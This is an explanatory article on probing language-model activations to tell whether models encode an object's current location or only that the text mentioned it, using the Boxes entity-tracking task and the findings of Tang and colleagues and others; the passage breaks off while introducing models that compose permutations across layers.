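# Mention probes and state probes: telling whether a language model encodes where an object is or only that the text named it

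## What does a probe measure, and what does it mean to know where an object is?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact from a neural network's internal activations, without changing the network. If the classifier does well on examples it was not trained on, researchers conclude that the activations carry information about the fact. The first such studies date from about 2015. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how the method flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in a layer's activations.

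Researchers later used probes to study whether a language model's activations encode the situation that a text describes. For example, if a text says that someone put an apple in a box and someone then moved it, the activations might record where the apple is now. They very probably also record that the text named an apple, and a classifier can do well on many questions about location with little more than that. Researchers therefore train both a mention probe, which predicts whether the text has named an object, and a state probe, which predicts where the object is after all the events told so far.

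### From a text to a trained probe

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every vector, partly through attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and partly through further computation on the token's own vector. The running total for a token is called its residual stream. Models such as CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B produce text from left to right, and their attention cannot use later tokens. A token's vector therefore holds no information about the text after it, and only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. The model uses that last vector, after the top layer, to compute a probability for each possible next token.

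The residual stream is the most common place to attach a probe, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey of the field. The researcher picks a layer and a token position, runs many texts through the model and saves the vector at that spot for each text. Each saved vector gets a label, say 1 if the watch is in Box 1 and 0 if it is not. A linear probe has one weight for every number in the vector, and its prediction is

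p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the saved vector, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the labels as well as they can. If there are eight possible answers and not two, the probe keeps a separate set of weights for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

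The classifier is kept simple because a larger one might work out the answer itself from raw material in the vector, and its success would then reveal little about the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, reports this argument and the opposing one, that the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a vector holds. The opposing argument concerns the total information in the vector (formally, the mutual information between vector and property), while the argument for simple probes concerns only information that is easy to read. For an object's location, the easily read information matters more. The text already contains everything needed to work out where the apple is, so finding that information somewhere in the activations would be less interesting than finding that the model has already worked out the location.

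### The Boxes task

Probing for location requires texts in which the exact place of every object is known. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, wrote a program that generates such texts. Its world has seven boxes and a stock of 100 objects (a book, a rock, a brain), with at most three objects in a box. Each scenario describes what the boxes contain and then gives twelve operations. PUT adds a new object to a box, REMOVE takes one out, and MOVE shifts one from box to box. The program generates only operations that are possible at that point in the scenario. After the description, and again after each operation, the model has to complete an unfinished sentence for every box, such as "Box 1 contains". That makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario, and Kim and Schuster sampled 2,200 scenarios. An answer counts as correct only if it lists every object in the box and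 no others.

Kim and Schuster deliberately made the setting dull so that a model couldn't use general experience to guess where objects are. Eggs in a recipe tend to end up in a bowl, but general experience doesn't help a model locate a brain in Box 4. They also wanted no single word or phrase to settle an answer, so they left out any operation that empties a whole box. One such instruction would reveal the box's contents regardless of what had happened earlier.

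Kim and Schuster tested what models write, which is an incomplete guide to what goes on inside them. As Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020) point out in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, a network may encode a property that is not directly accessible through its output. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) probed models on the Boxes task in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*.

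Tang and colleagues first changed the wording. The original descriptions have the form "Box 1 contains the apple". The query begins with the same words, so a model could sometimes succeed by copying whatever followed them the first time. In the new version, the apple "is in Box 1". Because the object's name now always comes before the box number, the vector at the box number can draw on both. They also added "the" to the end of the query, making it "Box 1 contains the". The model must then name something, so they could not ask about empty boxes.

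### One text and its labels

Tang and colleagues explain their probes with an example whose opening sentence distributes eight objects over the seven boxes. Then someone puts the watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text stops at "Box 1 contains the", and the correct continuation is peach, watch and apple, in any order. The labels are as follows.

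| Object | Declared location | Later event | Mention label | Current location | In Box 1 now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | Box 0 | moves to Box 1 | True | Box 1 | True |
| peach | Box 1 | none | True | Box 1 | True |
| watch | none | enters Box 1 by PUT | True | Box 1 | True |
| clock | Box 2 | none | True | Box 2 | False |
| jar | Box 2 | leaves by REMOVE | True | not present | False |
| television | Box 3 | none | True | Box 3 | False |
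| brain | Box 4 | none | True | Box 4 | False |
| book | Box 5 | none | True | Box 5 | False |
| pin | Box 6 | none | True | Box 6 | False |
| each of the other 91 objects | none | none | False | not present | False |

The last three columns correspond to three sets of 100 probes, with one probe per object. The mention probes output True or False, and nine of them should output True in this example. The probes for the column "Current location" choose among eight answers, the seven boxes and "not present". Tang and colleagues call them global state probes because their labels do not depend on the box named in the query. Eight of them should output a box and 92 should output "not present". The local state probes, in the last column, predict only whether an object is in the box named in the query, so three should output True and 97 False. All 300 probes take the same input, the vector at the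 final "the", and Tang and colleagues trained new probes for each layer.

Comparing global and local probes can help show when a model works out what a box contains. If the model kept an up-to-date record of all seven boxes in that vector, global probes could decode it. If the model gathered the contents of Box 1 only once the query named Box 1, local probes could succeed while global probes found nothing. The results of Tang and colleagues strongly favor the second possibility.

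### What a score is worth

Researchers score a probe on held-out texts, which were not used to train it. Tang and colleagues used 45 per cent of their scenarios for training, 10 per cent for development and 45 per cent for testing. The usual score is accuracy, the share of correct predictions, which means little by itself. Belinkov imagines an experiment that yields 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what a probe could score without the model's activations.

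In the example from the Boxes task, a set of local probes that always output False would be right about 97 objects out of 100 without detecting anything. To guard against this, Tang and colleagues weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency during training, so that a mistake about a rare True counted more than a mistake about a common False. They also reported non-trivial accuracy, which covers only the objects that the text mentions.

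On the nine objects that the example mentions, probes that always output "not present" (False) get only the jar's global label right, so their non-trivial accuracy falls to 11 per cent. They still get six of the nine local labels right, or 67 per cent, which is higher than the coin-toss score of about 50 per cent that Tang and colleagues give as chance for the local probes. Two further measures, recall and precision, expose such probes. Recall is the share of objects in the box that the probes find, which is zero if they always output False. Precision is the share of their True outputs that are correct.

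### Why a mention lasts and a location does not

A mention is an occurrence in the text of words that name an entity. State is what is true of an entity after all the events told so far, which in the Boxes task comes down to its current location. The two behave differently as a text grows longer. Let M(o, t) be 1 if the first t sentences name object o, and 0 otherwise. Adding a sentence can turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse:

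M(o, t + 1) ≥ M(o, t)

Once the text has named an object, no later event in the story changes that. After the jar leaves Box 2, the text has still named a jar. An object's location, however, can change with each sentence. If sentence t + 1 puts or moves o into box b, then L(o, t + 1) = b, whatever L(o, t) was. If the sentence removes o, the new value is "not present", and if it leaves o alone, the old value carries over. Keeping track of locations therefore requires replacing old entries, whereas mentions only need to be added to a list.

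In one respect, the Boxes task is easier than this makes it sound. Every operation names the object it affects, and PUT and MOVE also name the destination, so a reader can locate the apple from the last clause that names it, without following its earlier moves. Working out what a box contains is harder. The final contents of Box 1 depend on three clauses far apart in the text, and for other boxes the reader has to notice that an object has left.

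Linguists distinguished naming a thing from keeping track of it long before anyone probed language models. In *Discourse Referents* (1969), Lauri Karttunen imagined a device that keeps track of the individuals a discourse has mentioned and what it has said about them. The device must recognize when a sentence introduces a new individual, and the presence of a phrase like "a car" is not enough to show this. "It is black" can follow "I have a car" but not "I don't have a car", because only "I have a car" sets up what Karttunen called a discourse referent. A mention in the sense used for probes is therefore weaker than a discourse referent. The two coincide in the Boxes texts, which contain no negation and name only objects that exist in the story.

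*Arguing About Dynamic Meaning* (2020) traces the idea from Karttunen into the theories of Hans Kamp and Irene Heim. In Heim's theory, a sentence contributes a rule for turning one "file" of information into the next. These theories belong to dynamic semantics, which treats a piece of text as an instruction to update a context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) distinguishes two basic kinds of update. One adds to the set of discourse referents, and the other keeps the same set but narrows down what may be true of its members. Narrowing down does not quite fit an apple that moves from Box 0 to Box 1, since the apple cannot be in both boxes in one unchanging situation. The entry's comparison with computer memory is closer. If registers x, y and z hold 12, 117 and 3, the instruction z = x copies 12 into z, replacing the 3.

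In *New or Old?*, Loáiciga, Beyer and Schlangen (2022) tested for the first task of Karttunen's device. They trained probes on Transformer-XL, a language model, to tell whether a phrase in real-world text introduces an entity or refers back to one. A linear probe that saw only the vector of the phrase's main word reached 87 per cent accuracy. Labelling everything as new would have scored 58 per cent, and a probe on static word vectors, which are the same whatever the context, scored 73 per cent. The surrounding text therefore helped, though less than the 87 per cent alone suggests. The experiment did not test for location, and a model could pass it without recording where anything is.

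### Reading a fact is not the same as using it

Even if a state probe passed every check and did read the apple's current location, we still wouldn't know whether the model uses that information when it completes "Box 1 contains the". Belinkov attributes this problem to the experiment's design, in which the probe is trained after the model, on a separate task, and scored without regard to what the model goes on to predict. The score measures a correlation between activations and labels.

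Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so learning it could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the activations. Belinkov also cites evidence more favorable to probing from Lovering and colleagues, who found that models tended to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easy to extract.

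A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the fact may be missing from the activations, or it may be at another token or layer, or in a form that no weighted sum can pick out. Tang and colleagues partly addressed this by trying the other tokens of the query phrase and the full stop before it, and found that the final "the" gave the best results.

Saying that a model knows where the apple is can therefore mean that its activations encode the location, or that the model also uses this information to produce an answer. Probe scores are evidence for the first claim. Testing the second requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations during a run and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

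## Why can a record of what was mentioned pass for a record of where things are?

A probe can score high even if the model's activations don't encode where an object is. In the Boxes texts, an object can be in a box only if the text has named it. Most of the 100 possible objects are never named in a given text, so the right answer for them is "not present". A probe that detects only whether the text named an object can therefore be right about most objects without any information about boxes.

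The example text names nine objects, and eight of them are in a box at the end. Suppose the task is only to predict whether each of 100 objects is in a box. Answering yes for the nine named objects and no for the other 91 gets 99 right. The one mistake is the jar, which someone took out of Box 2. A researcher who saw this score, but not the rule that produced it, could easily take it as evidence that the model keeps track of what the boxes hold. Mention is a confound here because it coincides with being in a box so often that the score can't separate the two.

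Text can also reveal an answer indirectly, through associations between words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reran published probing analyses with static word vectors in place of a model's activations, to measure how much of the evidence was already present in these associations. Some of the original studies had tried to rule out this explanation by using texts that never named the fact in question, but static vectors passed that check too. Kim and Schuster's random placement of objects removes most such associations, but it can't remove mention, because a text has to name an object to say where it is.

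### Counting right answers in the example

The following figures are calculated from the example text, without running a model. On the global labels, always answering "not present" is correct for 92 of the 100 objects but only one of the nine named objects, the jar. Non-trivial accuracy therefore reveals when a global probe always gives the most common answer.

It also exposes a global probe that detects only mention. Such a probe could do no better than pick a box at random for each named object, so it would find the right box for 8 × 1/7 of them on average, or about one object in nine.

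The local labels are different. For Box 1, the constant answer "not in this box" gets six of the nine named objects right, and Box 1 is the fullest box. Over all seven queries there are 9 × 7 = 63 questions about named objects. The answer is yes for eight of them and no for the other 55, so the constant answer scores 87 per cent. (Without Box 0, which is empty by the end and so can't be queried, the score is 46 out of 54, or 85 per cent.)

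This happens because an object can be in only one box at a time. If the text names m objects and r of them are still in boxes at the end, the constant answer scores

1 − r / (7m)

over the seven queries. Since r can't be larger than m, the score never falls below 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Leaving out the unnamed objects makes "not present" a rare answer for the global probe, but "not in this box" remains by far the commonest answer for the local one.

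### Which score to report

Two simple rules that use no information about location show how much depends on the choice of score. One always answers "not in this box". The other answers "in this box" for every object that the text has named. The table gives their scores on all seven queries in the example, again calculated by arithmetic. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of True labels that a probe gets right and the share of False labels that it gets right.

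| Score | Always "not in this box" | "In this box" if named |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 100 objects | 692/700 = 99% | 645/700 = 92% |
| Accuracy, named objects | 55/63 = 87% | 8/63 = 13% |
| Recall | 0/8 = 0% | 8/8 = 100% |
| Precision | no True outputs | 8/63 = 13% |
| Balanced accuracy, all 100 objects | 50% | 96% |
| Balanced accuracy, named objects | 50% | 50% |

A researcher needs both recall and precision, because the rule based on names scores well on recall and only precision shows its errors. Balanced accuracy combines the two checks in one number, but only if the researcher leaves out the unnamed objects. Although balanced accuracy is a standard remedy for imbalanced labels, using it over all 100 objects would make the confound worse, because the rule based on names reaches 96 per cent by correctly rejecting every object that the text never mentions.

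Tang and colleagues encountered the weakness of non-trivial accuracy with local probes attached to the box numbers in the operation sentences. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes had 88 per cent non-trivial accuracy but only 29 per cent recall and 13 per cent precision. Guessing at random among the named objects would give about the same precision in the example, 8 in 63, though the texts in the experiment vary in how many objects they contain.

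The inverse-frequency weights that Tang and colleagues used in training also affect how a probe with only mention information would score. In the example, 8 of the 700 local labels are True and 692 are False, so each True would count 86.5 times as much as each False. For a named object, the odds of True are 8 to 55 before weighting and 692 to 55 after it. With the weights, the probe would therefore answer True for every named object and get 13 per cent non-trivial accuracy. Without them, it would always answer False and get 87 per cent. High non-trivial accuracy from a weighted probe is therefore some evidence that it has picked up more than mention, but the probe may still miss most of the objects in the box.

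Non-trivial accuracy, which covers only the named objects, is useless for a mention probe. All nine named objects have the label True, so a probe that always outputs True scores 100 per cent. On all 100 objects, that probe would score 9 per cent and one that always outputs False would score 91 per cent, but both would have a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. Researchers should score a mention probe on named and unnamed objects together, and a location probe on the named objects alone.

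A similar choice of baseline comes up when the probe has to name the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list of pairs, each linking an entity to a task, and then asked for one entity's task. There were 25 possible tasks, so a blind guess would be right 4 per cent of the time. But a text with six pairs contains only six of those tasks, and guessing among them would be right 17 per cent of the time, which Ravulapalli and Chadha call the present-set baseline. A probe on the last layer of one model, Pythia-1.4B, scored 9.6 times the blind guess but only 2.3 times the present-set baseline. Much of its apparent success could come from detecting which tasks the text mentioned.

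Kim and Schuster used a stricter baseline for the answers that models write in the Boxes task, which picks up to three objects at random from those that appear in the same clause as the queried box. For Box 1 in the example, the candidates are the peach, the watch and the apple, which is exactly the right answer. A method that only noted which words occur together could do well on this query without working out what any of the operations did.

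### What attention can copy

Transformers can carry mention forward with very little computation. Small units called attention heads do the copying in each layer. A head assigns a weight to each available token and adds up vectors in proportion to those weights:

c = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where vᵢ is a vector that the head computes from token i, and aᵢ is the weight of that token. If a head at the final "the" gives some weight to every object name, the sum c contains a contribution from "apple", another from "jar" and so on. A linear probe for the apple only has to pick out the apple's contribution. The head doesn't need to distinguish "put" from "remove", or to link the apple to any box. A sentence that takes the jar out of Box 2 even supplies a second copy of the word "jar".

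Tang and colleagues found signs of such copying in CodeLlama-13B. They added a sentence that put a new object into a box, then measured the object's logit (the score the model converts into a next-word probability) at the end of the query. The logit rose even when the query concerned a different box, so the mention alone had apparently made the object a more likely answer. The logit rose more when the boxes matched.

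*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) also suggests that information about an object's name can move directly from the text to the answer. In the paper's texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction then swaps the items of Box S and Box R. Oh and Demberg ran a model on two versions of a text that differed in one word, such as "sock" and "cup", and copied activations from one run into the other to find which ones changed the answer. Information about the sock went straight from the original word to the end of the question in the later layers, while information about the boxes passed through several positions on the way. They conclude that the models leave the original pairs unchanged and apply the swap when the question comes. They found this pattern in both Gemma and Llama models.

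Working out where an object is generally takes more steps than recording that the text mentioned it. If one sentence puts the apple in Box 1 and a later one puts it in Box 2, the text mentions both boxes with the apple, and only the order of the sentences shows which is right. Some events also depend on the results of earlier ones. If someone tips the contents of Box 1 into Box 2, the model also needs the earlier result, which is what Box 1 contained. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to compute a chain of such dependencies before it produces the next word. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) includes a theorem that deeper chains are harder for standard transformers. Its harder version of the Boxes task produces such chains by using 32 operations and putting items in only half of the boxes, so that each item goes through more operations.

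The ordinary Boxes texts require less than this. Every operation names the box that an object leaves, the box that it enters, or both. Whether object o is in box b therefore follows from a tally:

in(o, b) = declared(o, b) + arrivals(o, b) − departures(o, b)

For the apple and Box 0, the tally is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and for the apple and Box 1 it is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The order in which the events are added doesn't change the sum. Computing the tally still takes more than detecting mentions, because the model must link each object to the right box and tell arrivals from departures. But a correct answer doesn't prove that a model followed the events one by one. Tang and colleagues suspect that explicit names are the main reason the models in their study kept no running record, unlike small models that other researchers had trained on sequences of rearrangements.

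### Four things a location probe might read

A probe could also score well by picking up either of two kinds of information that fall between mention and current location. One is the place the text gives first for an object. For most objects this is the declared location, but for an object that arrives later, like the watch, it is the box in the PUT sentence. The other is the place the text gives last, which is the last box in the last sentence that names the object. The table applies all four readings to the global labels of the example (arithmetic).

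| What the probe reads | Apple | Peach | Jar | Right on 9 named objects | Right on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object was named | some box | some box | some box | about 1 | about 92 |
| Place first written beside it | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 | 7 | 98 |
| Place last written beside it | Box 1 | Box 1 | Box 2 | 8 | 99 |
| Current place | Box 1 | Box 1 | not present | 9 | 100 |

Non-trivial accuracy separates mention well from the other three readings. It separates those three from one another much less well, because only two objects in the example change place after the text first locates them. A probe that read only the first place the text gives for each object would score 78 per cent on the named objects, and no class weighting would reveal the problem.

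The first place a text gives for an object is a better guide to its current place when fewer objects move. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed for the contents of beakers after instructions to pour, drain or mix liquids. They reported that a "no change" guess, which repeats each beaker's initial contents, was right for 62.7 per cent of the beakers. Language models sometimes answer this way too. Kim and Schuster found that Flan-T5, a family of models trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the initial description of the boxes and seemed to ignore the operations. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, therefore split their results by the number of operations that affected the queried box. If no operation affected it, copying the initial description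 gives the correct answer.

The last-written place is harder to tell from the current one, and a model might also favor whatever the text mentioned most recently. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, asked people and models where an object had ended up in a short story. In the longer stories, they varied which object the question was about. If answers depended on recency, accuracy should have been higher for objects mentioned more recently. Among human participants, recency had no significant effect, while accuracy fell as the number of objects, places and movements grew. This control addresses how recently the story mentioned an object, but a reader could still answer by finding the last place written beside the object's name.

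In Oh and Demberg's swap, the last place written beside an object can differ from where the object is now. The instruction moves the sock from Box S to Box R without naming the sock, so the last place written beside it is still Box S. In the Boxes texts of Tang and colleagues, the two places differ only for objects that someone has removed, such as the jar.

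## What happens when mention probes and location probes are trained on the same activations?

Tang and colleagues trained their mention, global and local probes on the same vectors, so differences between the scores can't come from the choice of texts or tokens. The mention probes did well. The global probes, which had to locate every object among seven boxes, mostly failed. The local probes, which only had to say whether an object was in the queried box, had excellent accuracy but moderately good recall and precision.

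### Scores for the three sets

Tang and colleagues ran the main experiments on CodeLlama-13B, a model with extra training on code, then repeated them on the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The texts had up to twelve operations, and every box started with at least one object. Both models received the text without instructions or worked examples. The researchers trained the probes for each layer on about 5,000 items, each a text ending in a query. Training made 64 passes over these items and gave rare labels extra weight.

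In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes' non-trivial accuracy stayed above chance (about 12 per cent) but never reached 30 per cent. The local probes came close to 90 per cent, with chance nominally at 50 per cent, and the mention probes were also highly accurate. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The mention probes are a check on the method. Global probes could fail because the researchers picked an uninformative token, trained the probes badly or expected one vector to hold facts about too many objects. The mention probes worked with the same token, training and 100 objects, which makes these explanations unlikely. However, the global probes' task is harder because they must separate eight answers instead of two.

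A shortage of training data is another possible explanation. If other texts resemble the apple example, where eight of 100 objects end up in seven boxes, then a given object is in a given box in only about 57 of the 5,000 items (5,000 × 8/100 × 1/7). That is few for a probe with several thousand weights per answer. But by the same arithmetic, the local probes had equally few positive examples, and they did much better. The global probes' examples may have been less varied, since the same text with a different query has the same global labels. For a later set of probes, Tang and colleagues used the full training set to get more examples of rare labels. Training the global probes on the full set too would be an easy way to test whether they had too little data.

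The global probes' scores of just below 30 per cent are compatible with a vector that holds location information about the queried box alone. In the example, a probe that detected only mention would score about 11 per cent on the named objects. If the vector also encoded the contents of only the queried box, a global probe could predict that box for each object in it and "not present" for everything else. Over the six boxes in the example that still hold something, this rule is right for 14 of 54 named objects, or 26 per cent.

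### What the local probes find

At the final "the", the local probes in CodeLlama-13B had a non-trivial accuracy of 89 per cent. This is only slightly better than always answering "not in this box", which would be right 85 per cent of the time over the six boxes in the example that still hold something. The probes' recall of 63 per cent and precision of 57 per cent are much stronger evidence. Answering "in this box" for every named object would have a precision of only about 15 per cent over the same six boxes, so the vector must contain some information that links objects to the queried box.

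The probes' output is still far from an accurate list of the box's contents. For every 100 objects in the queried boxes, the probes find 63 and wrongly add about 48 others.

A local probe might also succeed at this token just by detecting the model's prediction of the next word. The model computes the logit of each possible next word as a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer's vector, after rescaling it. Every object name in these texts is a single token, so a linear probe for the apple could learn roughly the same weights that the model uses to compute the logit of "apple". This is most likely around the final layers, where the local probes did best. Their success there may show little more than that the model is about to name some of the right objects. The global probes can't use this shortcut, because the next word doesn't depend on what is in the other six boxes.

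### Looking for a record earlier in the text

If a model updates its record of each box as it reads, it might store that record at the box numbers in the operation sentences. In "Put the watch into Box 1", the number comes after the verb and the object, so its vector can include information from the whole operation and everything before it. Tang and colleagues trained probes at these tokens, which they call incremental probes. The labels give the contents of the named box at that point in the story. In the example, the labels at "Box 1" in the PUT sentence are True for the peach and the watch. At "Box 2" in the REMOVE sentence, only the clock's label is True. By the end of the MOVE sentence, Box 0 is empty and Box 1 contains the peach, watch and apple.

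| Token that the probe reads | Model | Non-trivial accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final "the" | CodeLlama-13B | 89% | 63% | 57% |
| Box number in the query | CodeLlama-13B | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Box numbers in the operations | CodeLlama-13B | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box numbers in the operations | Llama-3.1-70B | 85% | 51% | 15% |

The probes are almost as accurate at the box numbers in the operations as at the final "the", but their precision is only 13 per cent at the box numbers, compared with 57 per cent at "the". For every 100 objects that were in the named box, the incremental probes in CodeLlama-13B found 29 and wrongly added about 194. Probes at the box number in the query do no better, although it comes only two tokens before "the". Tang and colleagues conclude that the model puts together information about a box's contents only after the query has named the box.

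This evidence is weaker because Tang and colleagues trained the incremental probes only on the last layer, which they chose because the probes at the final "the" had done best around there. After "the", the next word should be an object in the box, so the last layers have to represent the information that the probe is trained to detect. But after the box number in an operation, the next token is normally a full stop, so the last layers may have lost location information that earlier layers contained.

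Another set of probes from the same study suggests that this is a real concern. Each of the 700 probes covered one pair of object and box and classified it as not existing, existing or ended through removal. When Tang and colleagues scored them on the pair in the current sentence, the probes at the box numbers were most accurate around layers 5 to 10, so those layers did encode what the current operation had done.

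They then retrained these probes to cover every pair the text had mentioned so far. If the vector at "Box 2" in "Remove the jar from Box 2" contained a running record, the probes should also be able to recover from it that the apple is in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. In CodeLlama-13B, accuracy on the accumulated pairs was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three answers. This is better evidence against a running record than the last-layer probes, because the same method had worked at the same tokens for the current sentence.

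### Looking for earlier states in earlier layers

A model that waits for the query could still go through the events in order afterwards, in successive layers. For Box 1 in the example, it might first represent the peach, then the peach and the watch, and finally all three objects. Tang and colleagues tested this with prior-state probes. They again used the vector at the final "the", but labeled it with what the queried box had contained one or more changes earlier.

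If the layers worked through the events in sequence, probes for an older state should be most accurate in an earlier layer than probes for the final state. If the model combined the events in parallel, older states should be readable in about the same layers as the final state, but less accurately, and only because their labels overlap with the final labels. In the example, a probe that read the final contents of Box 1 would correctly label eight of the nine named objects for the state one change earlier, and seven of the nine for the state before that.

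Both models showed the parallel pattern, regardless of how many times the queried box changed. Tang and colleagues counted only texts that the model had answered correctly, so a failure to do the task can't explain the result. But CodeLlama-13B rarely answers correctly on long sequences, so the results for those rest on a small share of the texts.

The overlap between labels also makes the test less sensitive. If two successive states differ by one object, most of the score comes from objects whose labels are the same in both, so the average might barely change if the older state appeared briefly in an early layer. Scoring the probes only on the object that changed, such as the apple in the last step, would make the test more sensitive.

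### Retrieval on demand

Tang and colleagues take these results together as evidence that the models leave information where the text introduced it and collect, at the end, what is needed to answer the query. On this reading, the models keep no running record of the world, either from token to token or from layer to layer.

They also traced how CodeLlama-13B does this for objects that start in a box or enter it by PUT. In early layers, attention heads at the box number in the original sentence pick up the position of the object named there. In middle layers, heads at the box number in the query attend to the earlier occurrence of the same number and copy that position. Other heads pass it to the final "the". In later layers, heads at "the" use the position to find the object's name in the text and raise its logit. For much of this process, the model passes along something like "the second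 object in the text", and it retrieves the word "peach" only in the last step.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found similar addresses in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The experiment gave the models texts containing several facts and a question about one of them, then examined the part of the activations that depended on the question. On sets of words not used in the fitting, whether the text mentioned the relevant fact first, second or later explained 66 per cent of the variation in Qwen, 29 per cent in Gemma and 49 per cent in Llama. The identity of the person in the question explained none of it.

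A state probe's failure in a middle layer is a poor guide to whether the model will answer correctly. A vector that holds an address for the peach doesn't yet hold the peach's name, so a probe trained to detect the peach can fail even though the model is about to retrieve the name. The same address also needs different labels in different texts, because the second object might be a peach in one and a rock in another.

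Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, distinguish looking up past tokens from maintaining a changing state. A transformer keeps the vectors for its whole input available, so it can often wait to select among them until it has to answer. A recurrent network passes a limited summary from each step to the next, so it has to select what to keep as the input arrives. On this view, it isn't surprising that a transformer with access to the whole story doesn't store a summary after every sentence.

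### Could the probes have missed a running record?

The global probes can find a record of all seven boxes only if one vector contains it. A transformer doesn't need to store the record that way, because later tokens can attend to any earlier one. It might be spread across the activations for different sentences, with the apple's location in one sentence's activations and the clock's in another's.

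In the Boxes texts, the last sentence that names an object determines where it is, and the three-answer probes can read what the current sentence has done to its object. The activations for the whole text therefore contain the information needed to work out the full state. Tang and colleagues' evidence is only against the claim that the model collects this information by box, or carries it forward, before it needs it. They looked at the tokens most likely to hold such a record, including the last full stop and the other words of the query, but they didn't train a probe that reads many tokens at once. Such a probe would be hard to interpret, because it could combine the information itself.

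Another possibility is that the final vector encodes the state in a form that a weighted sum can't read. The global probes were all linear, so they can't exclude this. Oh and Demberg avoided the problem in another experiment by copying activations instead of decoding them. They copied the vector at the full stop after the instruction from a run on one version of their swap text into a run on another version, then asked about each of the three boxes. If that vector contained a complete updated record, the copy should have changed the answers about all three, but it affected only the answer about the box that the experiment focused on. Copying the vector at the colon just before the answer had a stronger and more consistent effect across the boxes.

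The strong effect at the colon is not very informative, since the model produces its answer from that vector under either account. The weak effect at the full stop is more informative, because copying a whole vector transfers information in any form, so a non-linear record at that token should have transferred too. The test would still have missed a record spread over several tokens.

The most serious objection is that the models may have no record because they are bad at the task. The table gives exact-match scores from Tang and colleagues, which are the percentage of answers where a model listed exactly the right objects, by the number of operations that affected the queried box.

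| Operations on the queried box | CodeLlama-13B, bare text | Llama-3.1-70B, bare text | Llama-3.1-70B, two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
| 2 | 23.1 | 56.3 | 73.7 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 65.5 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 29.8 | 69.4 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 49.7 | 67.4 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 26.4 | 57.3 |

The scores are low partly because the models tend to say that empty boxes contain something. Without those boxes, CodeLlama-13B scores between 2.4 and 28.5 per cent. Exact match is also a strict standard. On texts with a single PUT, the model's most likely first word was a correct object 91 per cent of the time, but it listed all the objects correctly only about 19 per cent of the time. It often named only the original contents or only the newly added objects. Tang and colleagues also point to the local probes, which show that CodeLlama-13B computes something about the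 queried box.

These replies support the local result more than the global one. A model that names one correct object in Box 1 may not track what is in Box 4, in which case it has no accurate record of all seven boxes for a probe to find. The result for Llama-3.1-70B would resolve the objection if the probes had used the prompt with two worked examples, where the model does well, but they used the bare text, where it never got more than 56.3 per cent right. This difference might matter because Tang and colleagues saw signs elsewhere in their study that worked examples change how some models process removals.

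Oh and Demberg provide better evidence on this point because most of their models did the task well. Both Gemma models always ranked the right object first among the candidates. Llama-3.1-8B did so 99 per cent of the time, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B did so 71 per cent of the time. The results still suggested that the models apply the swap when they are asked the question, and they held up with more boxes and with a second, irrelevant swap. So good performance doesn't require a complete updated record, at least after one relevant change.

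Longer sequences could be different. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) gave models descriptions of people standing in a line, had pairs of them swap places up to ten times, and asked whether one person was now to the left or right of another. Without a prompt to reason in steps, Llama 3 70B answered correctly every time with no swaps, 82 per cent of the time after one swap and 54 per cent after two. Ignoring the swaps and answering from the starting order would have scored 58 per cent after two swaps. GPT-4o was right at least 96 per cent of the time for every number of swaps from one to ten.

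Researchers outside OpenAI can't train probes on GPT-4o because they have no access to its activations, so the models they can study may lack something that stronger ones have. Drożdż and Heilbron found that two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, score close to the maximum on short, natural-sounding stories. They leave open whether these models use the mechanism that Tang and colleagues describe or a different one. Probing the two models on those stories would test whether the conclusion holds in ordinary prose for models that can do the task.

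### Models that combine events as they go

Some transformers build up a state across their layers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models trained to give the final arrangement of a set of items after a sequence of permutations, or rearrangements. They found that the models learned one of two methods.

The simpler method relies on the fact that two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single one. Given four rearrangements a, b, c and d, a model can combine a with b and c with d in one layer, then combine the two results in the next:

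abcd = (ab)(cd)

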